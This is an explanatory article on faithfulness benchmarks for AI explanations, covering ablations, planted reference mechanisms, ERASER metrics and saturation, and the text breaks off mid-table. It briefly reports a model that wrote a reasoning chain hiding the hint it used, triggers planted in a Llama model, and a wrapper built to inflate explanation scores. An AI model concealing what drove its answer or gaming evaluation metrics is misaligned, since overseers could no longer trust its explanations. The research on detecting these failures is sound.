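# Designing benchmarks for the faithfulness of model explanations, and what happens when they saturate

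## What faithfulness, benchmark and saturation mean here

In research on explaining artificial intelligence, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced a model's output. Researchers have to ask about faithfulness because modern AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Researchers have devised many methods for producing explanations, and they test which methods work by scoring the explanations on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with an agreed way of marking.

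### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that earlier papers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other.

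Suppose a classifier has learned to sort film reviews into positive and negative by reading only the star rating in each one. It receives "A superb cast and a wonderful script, 5 stars" and outputs "positive". An explanation tool then highlights "superb" and "wonderful". Most readers would accept this explanation, since those words would have persuaded them. But deleting both words leaves the output positive, while changing only the 5 to a 1 flips it. The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would highlight "5 stars". It would look worse, as faithful explanations of bad models often do, because it would show that the classifier never learned to read a review.

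Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the explanation doesn't match the computation. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and set of inputs, which makes it sensible to score faithfulness.

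### Four kinds of explanation

Highlighted input words are the simplest kind of explanation. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a piece of evidence with a claim about the Rodney King riots and "the most populous county in the USA". A highlighting method scores each word by its importance to the verdict, and the top words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Some methods delete words and measure how much the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word's numerical representation.

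Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a language model produces step by step before its final answer. For the same claim, a model might write that the riots took place in Los Angeles County and that no other US county has more people, and then accept the claim. Researchers first prompted models for such text because it improved the models' results on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. The text can also be used as an explanation, but Sun warns that a coherent chain may still be a justification after the fact that leaves out what actually influenced the answer.

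Circuits concern the inside of the network. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that part of the network computes while processing a particular input. Most current language models are transformers, which represent each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to the list. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights for the other positions available to it and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Multi-layer perceptrons then transform the information at each position separately.

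A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. One example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Anna Kowalski" has appeared once and "Anna" comes up again, one head has already marked "Kowalski" as coming after "Anna", and the other uses that information to find "Kowalski" and make it the likely next word.

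The last kind consists of written descriptions of components or activations. A description of a component might read "this neuron responds to the word blue". A description of an activation covers one moment in the processing of one input. It may come from a verbaliser, a language model that turns another model's activations into text, and might read "the sentence is about a French city". These descriptions are easy to read, but also easy to overrate. Barez and colleagues point out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so "blue" can be correct and still leave out the other concepts the neuron responds to. They also cite researchers who doubt that every meaningful computation in a network can be described faithfully in human language.

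### Changing a signal to see what it does

Researchers check all these kinds of explanation largely through interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's input or internal signals, made to see how the output changes. Deleting "superb" from the film review was one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes interventions on internal signals, or activations, as central to research on the inside of networks, and adds that their results depend on choices that papers often leave unstated.

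The replacement value is one such choice. An ablation replaces a signal so that the information it carried is lost. Zero ablation uses zero as the replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is arbitrary for the model, with no reason to expect it to be a neutral value. If an activation normally lies between 7 and 9, zero is a value the later layers never received in training, so the resulting damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than from the missing information. Mean ablation inserts the average over some set of prompts, which would be about 8 here. Resampling inserts the same component's value from another prompt, usually one that differs from the original in the detail under study.

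Researchers test a circuit by letting the components inside it run as usual and replacing the signals from outside it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) treats this procedure as part of what a circuit claim means, so a claim must state its replacement rule to be definite enough to test. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is enough to produce it under that rule.

### What a benchmark contains

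Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task and that a research community shares to compare models. A faithfulness benchmark needs more parts because it usually ranks explanation methods rather than the models they explain. In the film review example, suppose there are 400 reviews, each with nine words and a rating, and a method must highlight the one of these ten items that decided the output.

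| Part | Role | In the film-review example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The systems whose outputs need explaining | The star-rating classifier |
| Cases | The inputs and outputs to explain | 400 reviews with their verdicts |
| Reference answer | What the evaluators compare an explanation with | The item that decided the verdict |
| Metric | The rule that turns the comparison into a number | Share of reviews with the right item highlighted |
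| Grader | The person or program that applies the rule | A script; for free text, often a language model |
| Baselines | Simple methods that put the score in proportion | Highlighting an item at random |

The reference answer is the difficult row. It can be a planted mechanism, a computation the evaluators built or trained into the model so that they know the right explanation. It can also be a human label, a published analysis or the result of an intervention.

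When a method returns a suspicion score instead of a choice, as a detector of unfaithful explanations might, the usual metric is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case, here an unfaithful explanation, above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two unfaithful explanations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two faithful ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The unfaithful explanation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Barez and colleagues mention simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predicted whether a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold for an alarm or how many false alarms would follow.

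### Why the right answer is harder to come by

Capability benchmarks test what a model can do, and somebody usually knows the right answer, such as the total of a sum or whether a program passes its tests. The true computation that a faithful explanation would describe is usually unknown, and if it were known, there would be little need for the explanation. Looking at more outputs does not reveal what that computation was, because two models can behave identically while computing their outputs in entirely different ways. Sun notes that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these proxies can contradict one another about the same explanation.

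In the film review example, using human labels as a proxy for faithfulness can reverse the ranking of explanation methods. Evaluators might ask people to mark the item that makes each review positive, and use the marks as reference answers. People mark "superb", so the method that highlights "superb" gets a perfect score and the faithful method, which highlights "5 stars", gets zero. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human-provided labels nor human ratings of explanation quality. They write that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

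Showing that explanations help people at their work does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

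Benchmark scores affect decisions mostly indirectly, when a developer or an auditor picks an explanation method because it scored well and somebody else then acts on its explanations. Shanklin and colleagues describe developers who look for the spurious feature behind an error, and who will fix the wrong thing if the explanation is unfaithful. A clinician may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. US lenders who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and there are proposals to generate those notices with explanation methods, so an unfaithful method would put false reasons into a legal document. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. Which errors matter most depends on the user. Subhash, Chen and colleagues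 (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a loan applicant who acts on a list of features needs every item on it to be real, while a scientist looking for discoveries can discard false items and cares more about not missing a true one. Regulators use benchmarks too. Under the EU AI Act, according to Eriksson and colleagues, benchmarks are expected to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, though those provisions concern performance and not explanations.

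### Floor, ceiling and saturation

A score of 60% means little unless we know what the worst and best possible explanations would score. The floor is the score of an explanation that carries no information about the model's computation. Random highlighting in the film-review benchmark gets one item in ten right, but the floor may be much higher than 10%. If the rating always comes last, the rule "highlight the last item" scores 100% against correct reference answers without using any information about the classifier.

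The ceiling is the highest score a perfect explanation method could get, given errors in the labels and the grader. If 20 of the 400 reference answers are wrong, a perfect method scores 95%, and a method that scores 98% has learned some of the errors.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading methods score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. This definition follows *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied 60 language-model benchmarks and requires that the top scores be statistically indistinguishable and approach the ceiling. If the top scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. In that case, all the methods may be equally poor, or the test may be too noisy to tell them apart.

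Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark is valid, top scores near its ceiling may mean that the task is solved. But a faithfulness benchmark may well not be valid. For example, five methods that all highlight the praise in film reviews would saturate the benchmark that uses human labels, even if none of them were faithful.

To decide whether top scores are alike, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with its standard error, the amount by which such a gap would typically vary by chance:

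SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and m is the effective number of test cases. m is set to the square root of the actual number so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores divided by SE. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and near 0 when it is large.

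The choice of m greatly affects the index. If the best method on the film reviews scores 95% and the fifth scores 91%, then with 400 cases m is 20, the standard error is about 8 points, and the index is 0.78, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. With m at the full 400, the standard error falls below 2 points and the index drops to 0.007, in their lowest band. When they switched to full test-set sizes, the order of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band. Their count of 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation therefore holds for one setting of m, and the ranking is more robust. They also use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index can be high when the top scores are close together, even if they are all around 40%.

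## Deciding what the explanation claims and what to check it against

When a tool highlights "superb" and "wonderful" in a film review, it leaves the meaning of the highlighting open. One reader may think the classifier needs those words to output "positive", while another may think those words alone would be enough. These claims need different tests, so anyone building a benchmark has to pick a claim before looking for reference answers.

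### Three choices behind a faithfulness score

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria for highlighted inputs in one mathematical form and found that the criteria differ in three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results into a single score. They argue that none of these choices follows from the word "faithful".

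Their example shows how much the claim matters. A model reads four features, each on or off, and its score is 20 when all four are on. Three explanations assign different importance numbers to the features. The sufficiency test leaves only an explanation's top two features on, and a higher remaining score is better. The comprehensiveness test turns those two off, and a larger drop in the score is better. The infidelity test treats each importance number as a prediction of how far the score drops when that feature alone is turned off, and averages the squared errors. The true drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1.

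| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Score with only the top two on | Score with the top two off | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. A predicts every single-feature change perfectly but comes last on the other two tests. Each test checks a different claim, so the rankings can differ without any test being wrong.

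The altered inputs depend largely on what replaces a removed feature. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) contrast two rules. An interventional replacement ignores the features left in place, while an observational one uses values that normally accompany them. Suppose that reviews containing "superb" nearly always carry 5 stars. If we remove the rating and replace it with one that usually accompanies "superb", the new rating is usually 5 stars again and the output hardly changes. Observational scores therefore tend to spread importance over correlated features, including ones the model never uses. Liu and colleagues call this rule "true to the data" and the interventional one "true to the model", and recommend the second for explaining why a model refused a loan. The interventional rule also suits faithfulness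 better, although it produces odd inputs such as a rave review with one star.

How a benchmark combines results can also reverse a ranking. If A's numbers were all doubled to 24, 6, 4 and 2, their correlation with the true drops would still be 1, but their infidelity would be 39.5, worse than B's or C's. A benchmark based on correlation would give a perfect score to an explanation that states every effect as twice its true size.

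Shanklin and colleagues examined whether an explanation's intended use can settle these choices, taking as their case the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares. The purpose of the notice helps to choose the reference profile. Applicants need to know where they fell short, which favours a profile close to the approval line over an ideal customer's.

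It helps less when factors interact. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present, while missed payments and recent credit inquiries add 3 and 2.5 on their own. The procedure splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit-use entry was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve fails in a different case, when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither gets any blame. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open and ask evaluators to state and defend the one they make.

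All eight criteria use only the model's output scores, so evaluators can't use them to distinguish models that behave alike but compute their outputs differently. To check a claim about the computation, evaluators need a reference answer from another source.

### Networks built by hand

The most direct way to know what a network computes is to write its weights yourself. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this for a set of small networks, each with one simple behaviour, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. They generated matching data for each network, derived reference importance scores from the known formula, and measured how far each explanation method's scores were from the reference. They usually defined an input's reference score as the change in output when that input goes from zero to its actual value. In the simplest network, which computes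 a weighted sum, weights of 2 and −3 with inputs of 5 and 1 give reference scores of 10 and −3. Every method they tried did well on this network.

Because the mechanism is known for certain, a bad score points to a fault in the method or its code. One network had inputs that could not affect its prediction, so a good method should give them no importance. DeepLIFT passes importance backwards through the layers. The version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. When Lee and colleagues applied the method as its inventors had described it, the error fell to zero. Without a known answer, they could easily have blamed the method for a fault in the software.

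But a known mechanism doesn't always imply a unique set of importance scores. Suppose a network multiplies a number by 1 when a switch is off and by 3 when it is on. With the number at 2 and the switch on, the output is 6. If we zero the number first, the output falls by 6 and turning off the switch then changes nothing, so the number gets a score of 6 and the switch gets 0. If we turn off the switch first, the switch gets 4 and the number gets 2. *XAI-Units* bases its reference scores on the first order for this kind of network, but on the switch-first order for another kind, in which a switch cancels an input. A Shapley value averages over all orders, so it would give 4 to the number and 2 to the switch, which the benchmark counts as an error. This convention helps to explain why the Shapley-based method had an average error of 0.073 on the switch networks while three gradient-based methods,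 which use the sensitivity of the output to small input changes, had none.

Networks with hand-written weights can also behave differently from trained ones. On the hand-written networks with cancelling inputs, the gradient-based methods had errors of 0.175, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 on networks trained for the same task. The cancellation pushes the gradient to zero in the hand-written networks, so these methods give no importance to either input. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the conflict over several neurons, which preserves some of the gradient. But trained networks are a less certain test because they only approximate the formula behind the reference scores.

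### Behaviours planted through training data

Another approach lets ordinary training put the mechanism into the model. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, worked with classifiers of film, phone and book reviews, in the following steps:

1. Pick two words at random from the vocabulary.
2. Find every training review that contains both, and give them all whichever label was rarer among them.
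3. Train a classifier on the altered data.
4. Check on unseen reviews with both words that the classifier follows the planted rule at least 90% of the time. The average was 95%.
5. Take test reviews whose label the rule flips, and count how many of the two words appear among an explanation method's top choices.
6. Repeat with new words and average the results.

This works on any type of classifier and needs no human labels. In most comparisons on models too complex to read directly, a greedy method that removes the words with the largest effect on the output matched or beat LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that fit a simple linear model around each input. This surprised Sippy and colleagues, because the planted rule depends on an interaction between words and the greedy method ignores interactions. But the rule needs both words, so deleting either one breaks it, and each word looks important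 by itself. A rule that either word could trigger would be much harder for the greedy method, because the rule would still apply after one word was deleted. Sippy and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of rules may have suited the greedy method.

The main weakness is that step 4 checks the classifier's behaviour, not its computation. If "cotton" and "candy" always appear together and the planted rule uses "cotton", the classifier can match the rule's output perfectly by reading "candy". A faithful explanation would then highlight "candy" and score lower. Sippy and colleagues partly checked for this with logistic regression and decision trees, whose workings people can read directly. The words these models relied on most always matched the planted ones. The more complex models can't be checked this way.

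Their remedy is to average over many random rules, so that every explanation method is penalized equally, and to use the scores only for comparing methods. This makes the test fairer but no more informative. If two words always occur together, a perfectly faithful method identifies the planted one half the time, and so does a method that picks between them at random. The best expected score is then 50%, and the test can't distinguish the two methods. Real word pairs are less correlated than this. The highest correlation between any two terms in the three datasets was 0.62.

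Lee and colleagues planted a comparable rule in a small Llama model by training it further to output a single Chinese character whenever the rare word "Bumfuzzle" appeared in the prompt. They made two versions, the second trained more heavily, and both followed the rule in every test. They then measured how much importance explanation methods assigned to the trigger word. A method that deletes words one at a time scored 0.078 on the first version and 1.000 on the second. Either the method worked badly on the first version or other words in the prompt also contributed to the output there, and the reference answer can't be used to determine which. The second version fits the reference better, but the heavier training had cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%. The five methods tested still ranked in the same order on both versions.

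### Compiled and specially trained transformers

A reference for circuits has to specify internal components as well as inputs. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, produces transformers whose components are specified in advance. The evaluator writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to computations a transformer can perform. Operations that move or average information across positions become attention heads, and operations on a single position become multi-layer perceptrons. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the list of numbers that passes between layers, then sets the transformer's weights.

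One example program reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One perceptron marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head in a later layer averages the marks up to the current position. For "x a x c", the final answer is 0.5. The correct circuit contains both components, and the evaluator knows what each computes.

Compiled weights look very little like learned ones. In a compiled model, each variable has its own place and most of the network does nothing, whereas trained networks mix many concepts in the same neurons. A circuit-finding method could therefore do well on compiled models simply because they are so neatly organized.

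InterpBench, released by Gupta and colleagues in 2024, keeps the known circuit but obtains the weights by training. The evaluator starts with a circuit, often one taken from a Tracr program, and assigns each of its parts to a component of an ordinary transformer. Training then combines three goals:

- The transformer has to give the right outputs.
- When the trainer copies the value of a circuit component from one input into the run on another, the output has to change just as it would if the same swap took place in the original program.
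- When the trainer makes such a swap in a component outside the circuit, the output has to stay the same.

Without the last goal, components outside the intended circuit could also influence the answer, and a method that correctly found them would be penalised. The resulting models are more realistic than compiled ones and serve as a test for ranking circuit-finding methods. Their ground truth is less certain, though, because training only approximately meets its goals, and the swaps determine what a component contributes but not how it calculates it. They are also still small models trained to fit a predefined diagram, and a large language model may not be organised so neatly.

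### Human labels on written reasoning

Nobody can compile a large language model's reasoning from a program, so some benchmarks for written reasoning rely on human readers. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,000 samples of written reasoning, or traces. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced them in response to questions about logic, factual knowledge, mathematics and biology.

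Two experts labelled the traces in three rounds. First, they worked separately, marking each trace as faithful or unfaithful, stating their confidence, and identifying the steps at fault. Next, they discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they still could not settle. Shen and colleagues report Cohen's kappa values between 0.81 and 0.97 in the four domains, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These values describe agreement at the end of the process, so two people labelling the same traces without conferring might well agree less.

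The experts looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness. Post-hoc reasoning justifies an answer the model had already reached, and a spurious chain has steps that don't connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24% of the unfaithful cases, followed by selective explanation at 20%.

Shen and colleagues accept that the model's real reasoning can't be observed, so they use visible signs as a substitute, on the grounds that unfaithful reasoning often leaves some in the text. This is reasonable in some cases, such as when the steps lead to one answer and the model gives another, because the text has clearly left something out. The experts also labelled 189 traces with wrong answers as faithful, so they weren't simply marking wrong answers as unfaithful. But "post-hoc" describes what happened inside the model before or during the writing, and a smooth text may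 show no sign of it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama answered a mathematics question with E and then, given a hint that the answer was B, wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second text would have no reason to doubt it. Skipped steps raise the opposite problem, because the model may have done a missing step internally without writing it down.

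Knowing whether an answer is correct may also affect how the experts label a trace. In the data Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 45% of the traces with wrong answers are labelled "unfaithful", against 14% of those with right answers. Models may rationalise more when they are wrong. But Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts could see whether each answer was correct, and people who know an answer is wrong tend to look harder for faults. The labels can't separate these two causes, so I would treat them as a record of visible defects in the reasoning, which overlap with unfaithfulness to an unknown degree.

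### A mistake in the documentation

Good labels can still lead to wrong results if their documentation is wrong. The released data for FaithCoT-Bench gives each trace a code from 1 to 4 that records whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was faithful. In the data, codes 1 and 2 mark faithful and unfaithful traces with wrong answers, and codes 3 and 4 mark faithful and unfaithful traces with right answers. The documentation reversed right and wrong, so anyone who followed it would have reported results for right answers as results for wrong ones.

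Angdembay and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the codes with the answers stored in the same files. The documentation said that code 3 meant a wrong answer, but 679 of the 682 traces with that code had right answers. They then recalculated the accuracy figures from the original paper and could reproduce them only with the reading that the data supported. The problem, which was in the documentation rather than the labels, was reported on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July 2026, and the documentation was corrected on 27 July.

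The same check also showed that the counts differ. The original paper reports 1,183 traces, while the release has 1,303 with valid codes, and the number of unfaithful traces with right answers fell from 185 to 107. As a result, the share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%. Users of any reference data should record which version they used, compare the labels with a fact they can verify independently, and try to reproduce at least one published number before running their own experiments. These steps take an afternoon at most, and here they would have prevented a reversal of the findings.

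### Published analyses, and interventions with no reference

For circuits in real models, evaluators often use an earlier research team's findings as the reference answer. In 2022, Wang and colleagues analysed how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced internal signals, traced the effects, and attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Later researchers have used such lists to score automatic circuit-finding methods, counting how many of the listed components each method recovers and how many others it adds.

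Using a real model is a great advantage, but the list of components is itself an explanation that somebody found with imperfect tools. A new method that finds a component the first team overlooked will score lower for it, and researchers have since found errors in published analyses. Sippy and colleagues make a similar objection to scoring one explanation method by its agreement with another. They argue that agreement is no reason to trust either method unless somebody has shown that the reference method is faithful.

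The remaining option is to use no reference answer and judge the explanation by how the model responds to an intervention. This works on any model one can run, and the result is a fact about that model, but its meaning depends on the three choices that Shanklin and colleagues describe. As with zero ablation, part of the response may also come from unfamiliar input. Sippy and colleagues raise this concern about removing features.

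There are two ways to reduce that problem. One is to remove the important features from all the data and retrain the model, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. This takes many training runs, and the evaluator ends up testing new models instead of the one that needed explaining. The other is to use artificial data with a known distribution, as Liu and colleagues do, so that one can calculate exactly which values could plausibly replace a missing feature. The number of features limits this approach, because exact Shapley values require evaluating every subset of them, and there are 1,024 subsets for 10 features and over a million for 20.

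Intervention tests without a reference answer can also be circular. The greedy method in *Data Staining* selects the words whose removal changes the output most, which is nearly what a deletion test measures, so the test favors it. An independent reference answer, even from a much simpler model, is a useful check on such a result.

The table compares the options on the three things an evaluator usually has to trade against one another.

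| Source of the reference | Certainty of the reference | Realism of the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built network | Very high for the mechanism; importance scores may still depend on a convention | Low | Little computing, but a new design for each behaviour |
| Altered training data | Medium; the model may reach the same behaviour by another route | Medium to high, depending on how heavily the training changes the model | One training run per planted rule |
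| Compiled transformer | Very high | Low; the weights are unusually tidy | Low once somebody has written the program |
| Transformer trained to match a circuit | High, but approximate | Medium; learned weights in a small model | Training and checks for each circuit |
| Human labels on reasoning | Low for causes, higher for visible defects | High | Expert time for every trace |
| Published analysis | Medium to low; may be incomplete or wrong | High | Low to reuse, very high to produce |
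| Intervention with no reference | High for the measured response, but its meaning depends on the evaluator's choices | High | Low for single deletions, high with retraining or many combinations |

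## Scoring explanations that highlight parts of the input

Most benchmarks score highlights without a reference answer. Evaluators delete the highlighted words, or keep only those words, and record how the model's confidence changes. A method can score well on this test for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests described earlier into standard metrics, which they released along with seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Write m(x) for the model's confidence in the label it predicts for a text x, r for the highlighted words, and x∖r for the text without them. Then:

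comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and a tool highlights "like" and "great". If removing those words lowers the confidence to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.3. If keeping only those words lowers it to 0.6, sufficiency is 0.1. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better in this version, because the highlighted words alone preserve more of the confidence. Some later papers reverse the subtraction for sufficiency, which would give −0.1 here and make higher values better. Readers who compare papers without checking the sign may rank the methods backwards.

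The scores also depend on the model's confidence and the number of highlighted words. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's confidence on the full text, so its maximum is 0.7 in this example but would be 0.95 for a model with 95% confidence. Highlighting the entire review gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but explains nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compute each metric with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or word fragments) highlighted, then average the results.

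They published the scores of random highlights for comparison. On film reviews, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, against 0.129 for attention (which uses the model's attention weights as importance scores), 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME. On reports of medical trials, attention matched the human marks far better than any other method, scoring 0.506 out of a perfect 1, against 0.014 for random highlights. Its comprehensiveness there was −0.002, no better than random. The underlying classifier was poor on this dataset, but the gap still shows that a method's agreement with people is a weak guide to its scores on these metrics.

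### When deletion damages the text

Without its highlighted words, the example reads "I this movie. The acting is." As with zero ablation, part of the drop in confidence may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing words.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier that recognised 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so most of the original fall probably happened because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

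Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that removing words has an unambiguous effect on a particular model's output, but argue that this effect isn't what people expect an explanation to describe. They imagine a classifier trained on single words, and an evaluator who replaces each word with a special "mask" token that never appeared in training. Every importance score then depends on the classifier's output for the mask token. The classifier had no data to learn that output from, so the output comes largely from accidents such as the random numbers at the start of training. Part of each score therefore reflects those accidents, whereas readers want to know what the model learned from its data.

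How tokens are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. For one model on short film reviews, cutting the tokens out of the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than leaving them in place and blocking the model's attention to them.

### Retraining, and training with gaps

Hooker and colleagues proposed to retrain the model after each removal, a procedure they call ROAR (remove and retrain):

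1. Score the importance of every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better importance method.

They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone. On real photographs, three popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Only two variants, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

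The study needed 540 altered datasets, and Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and removal level. Retraining can also give a faithful explanation a poor score when the input contains redundant information. If reviews contain both "5 stars" and "5/5" and the original classifier uses only "5 stars", a classifier retrained without that phrase can use "5/5" instead. Accuracy stays the same, so the highlight on "5 stars" scores poorly even though it was faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the procedure is also persistently biased towards blurry importance maps.

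Another fix, which takes less computation, is to train the model on texts with missing words before testing it. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words. It also made many explanations look worse. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, they tried random highlightings of each text and kept the one with the best comprehensiveness. Removing the highlighted words lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points on ordinary models and 31.6 on those trained with gaps. Hase and colleagues think the metric is easier to maximise on text unfamiliar to the model, because it is easier to find a combination of words that pushes confidence to 0 or 1.

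Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this approach further with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. When fine-tuning it for each task, they left half of every batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. This did not reduce performance on normal text on the 16 datasets they tried, though training took about twice as many passes through the data. They also tested whether masked text was still unlike what the model had been trained on, by comparing the model's internal activations with those on randomly masked validation text. Only the models trained with masks passed this test consistently.

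Evaluators can use masked training only if they control how the model is trained. Adding it to a classifier that a company has already deployed produces a different classifier, so the result doesn't describe the deployed one. Madsen and colleagues also note that the method doesn't carry over directly to models that generate text from left to right, which include most current language models.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

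In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) asked how much someone could improve scores on the *ERASER* metrics without improving the explanations. They used BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but the experiment doesn't depend on anything peculiar to that model. It relies on the fact that a full review, a handful of highlighted words and a review with words removed are easy to tell apart.

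The procedure starts from a trained classifier and an explanation method:

1. For each training review, make two extra texts, one with only the highlighted words and one with everything else.
2. Train a second model, the case detector, to recognise whether a text is a full review, a set of highlights or a remainder. For the last two, it also has to recover the label that the classifier gave the full review. With two labels, there are five cases.
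3. Put a wrapper around both models. For a full review, it returns the original classifier's output. For highlights, it returns a confidence of 1 in the recovered label, and for a remainder it returns 0.

In the earlier example, the wrapped classifier still gives 0.7 on the full review, and the tool still highlights "like" and "great". But its confidence on the remaining words is now 0 instead of 0.4, so comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible value.

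On the film reviews in *ERASER*, with the top 10% of tokens as the explanation, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Explanation method | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
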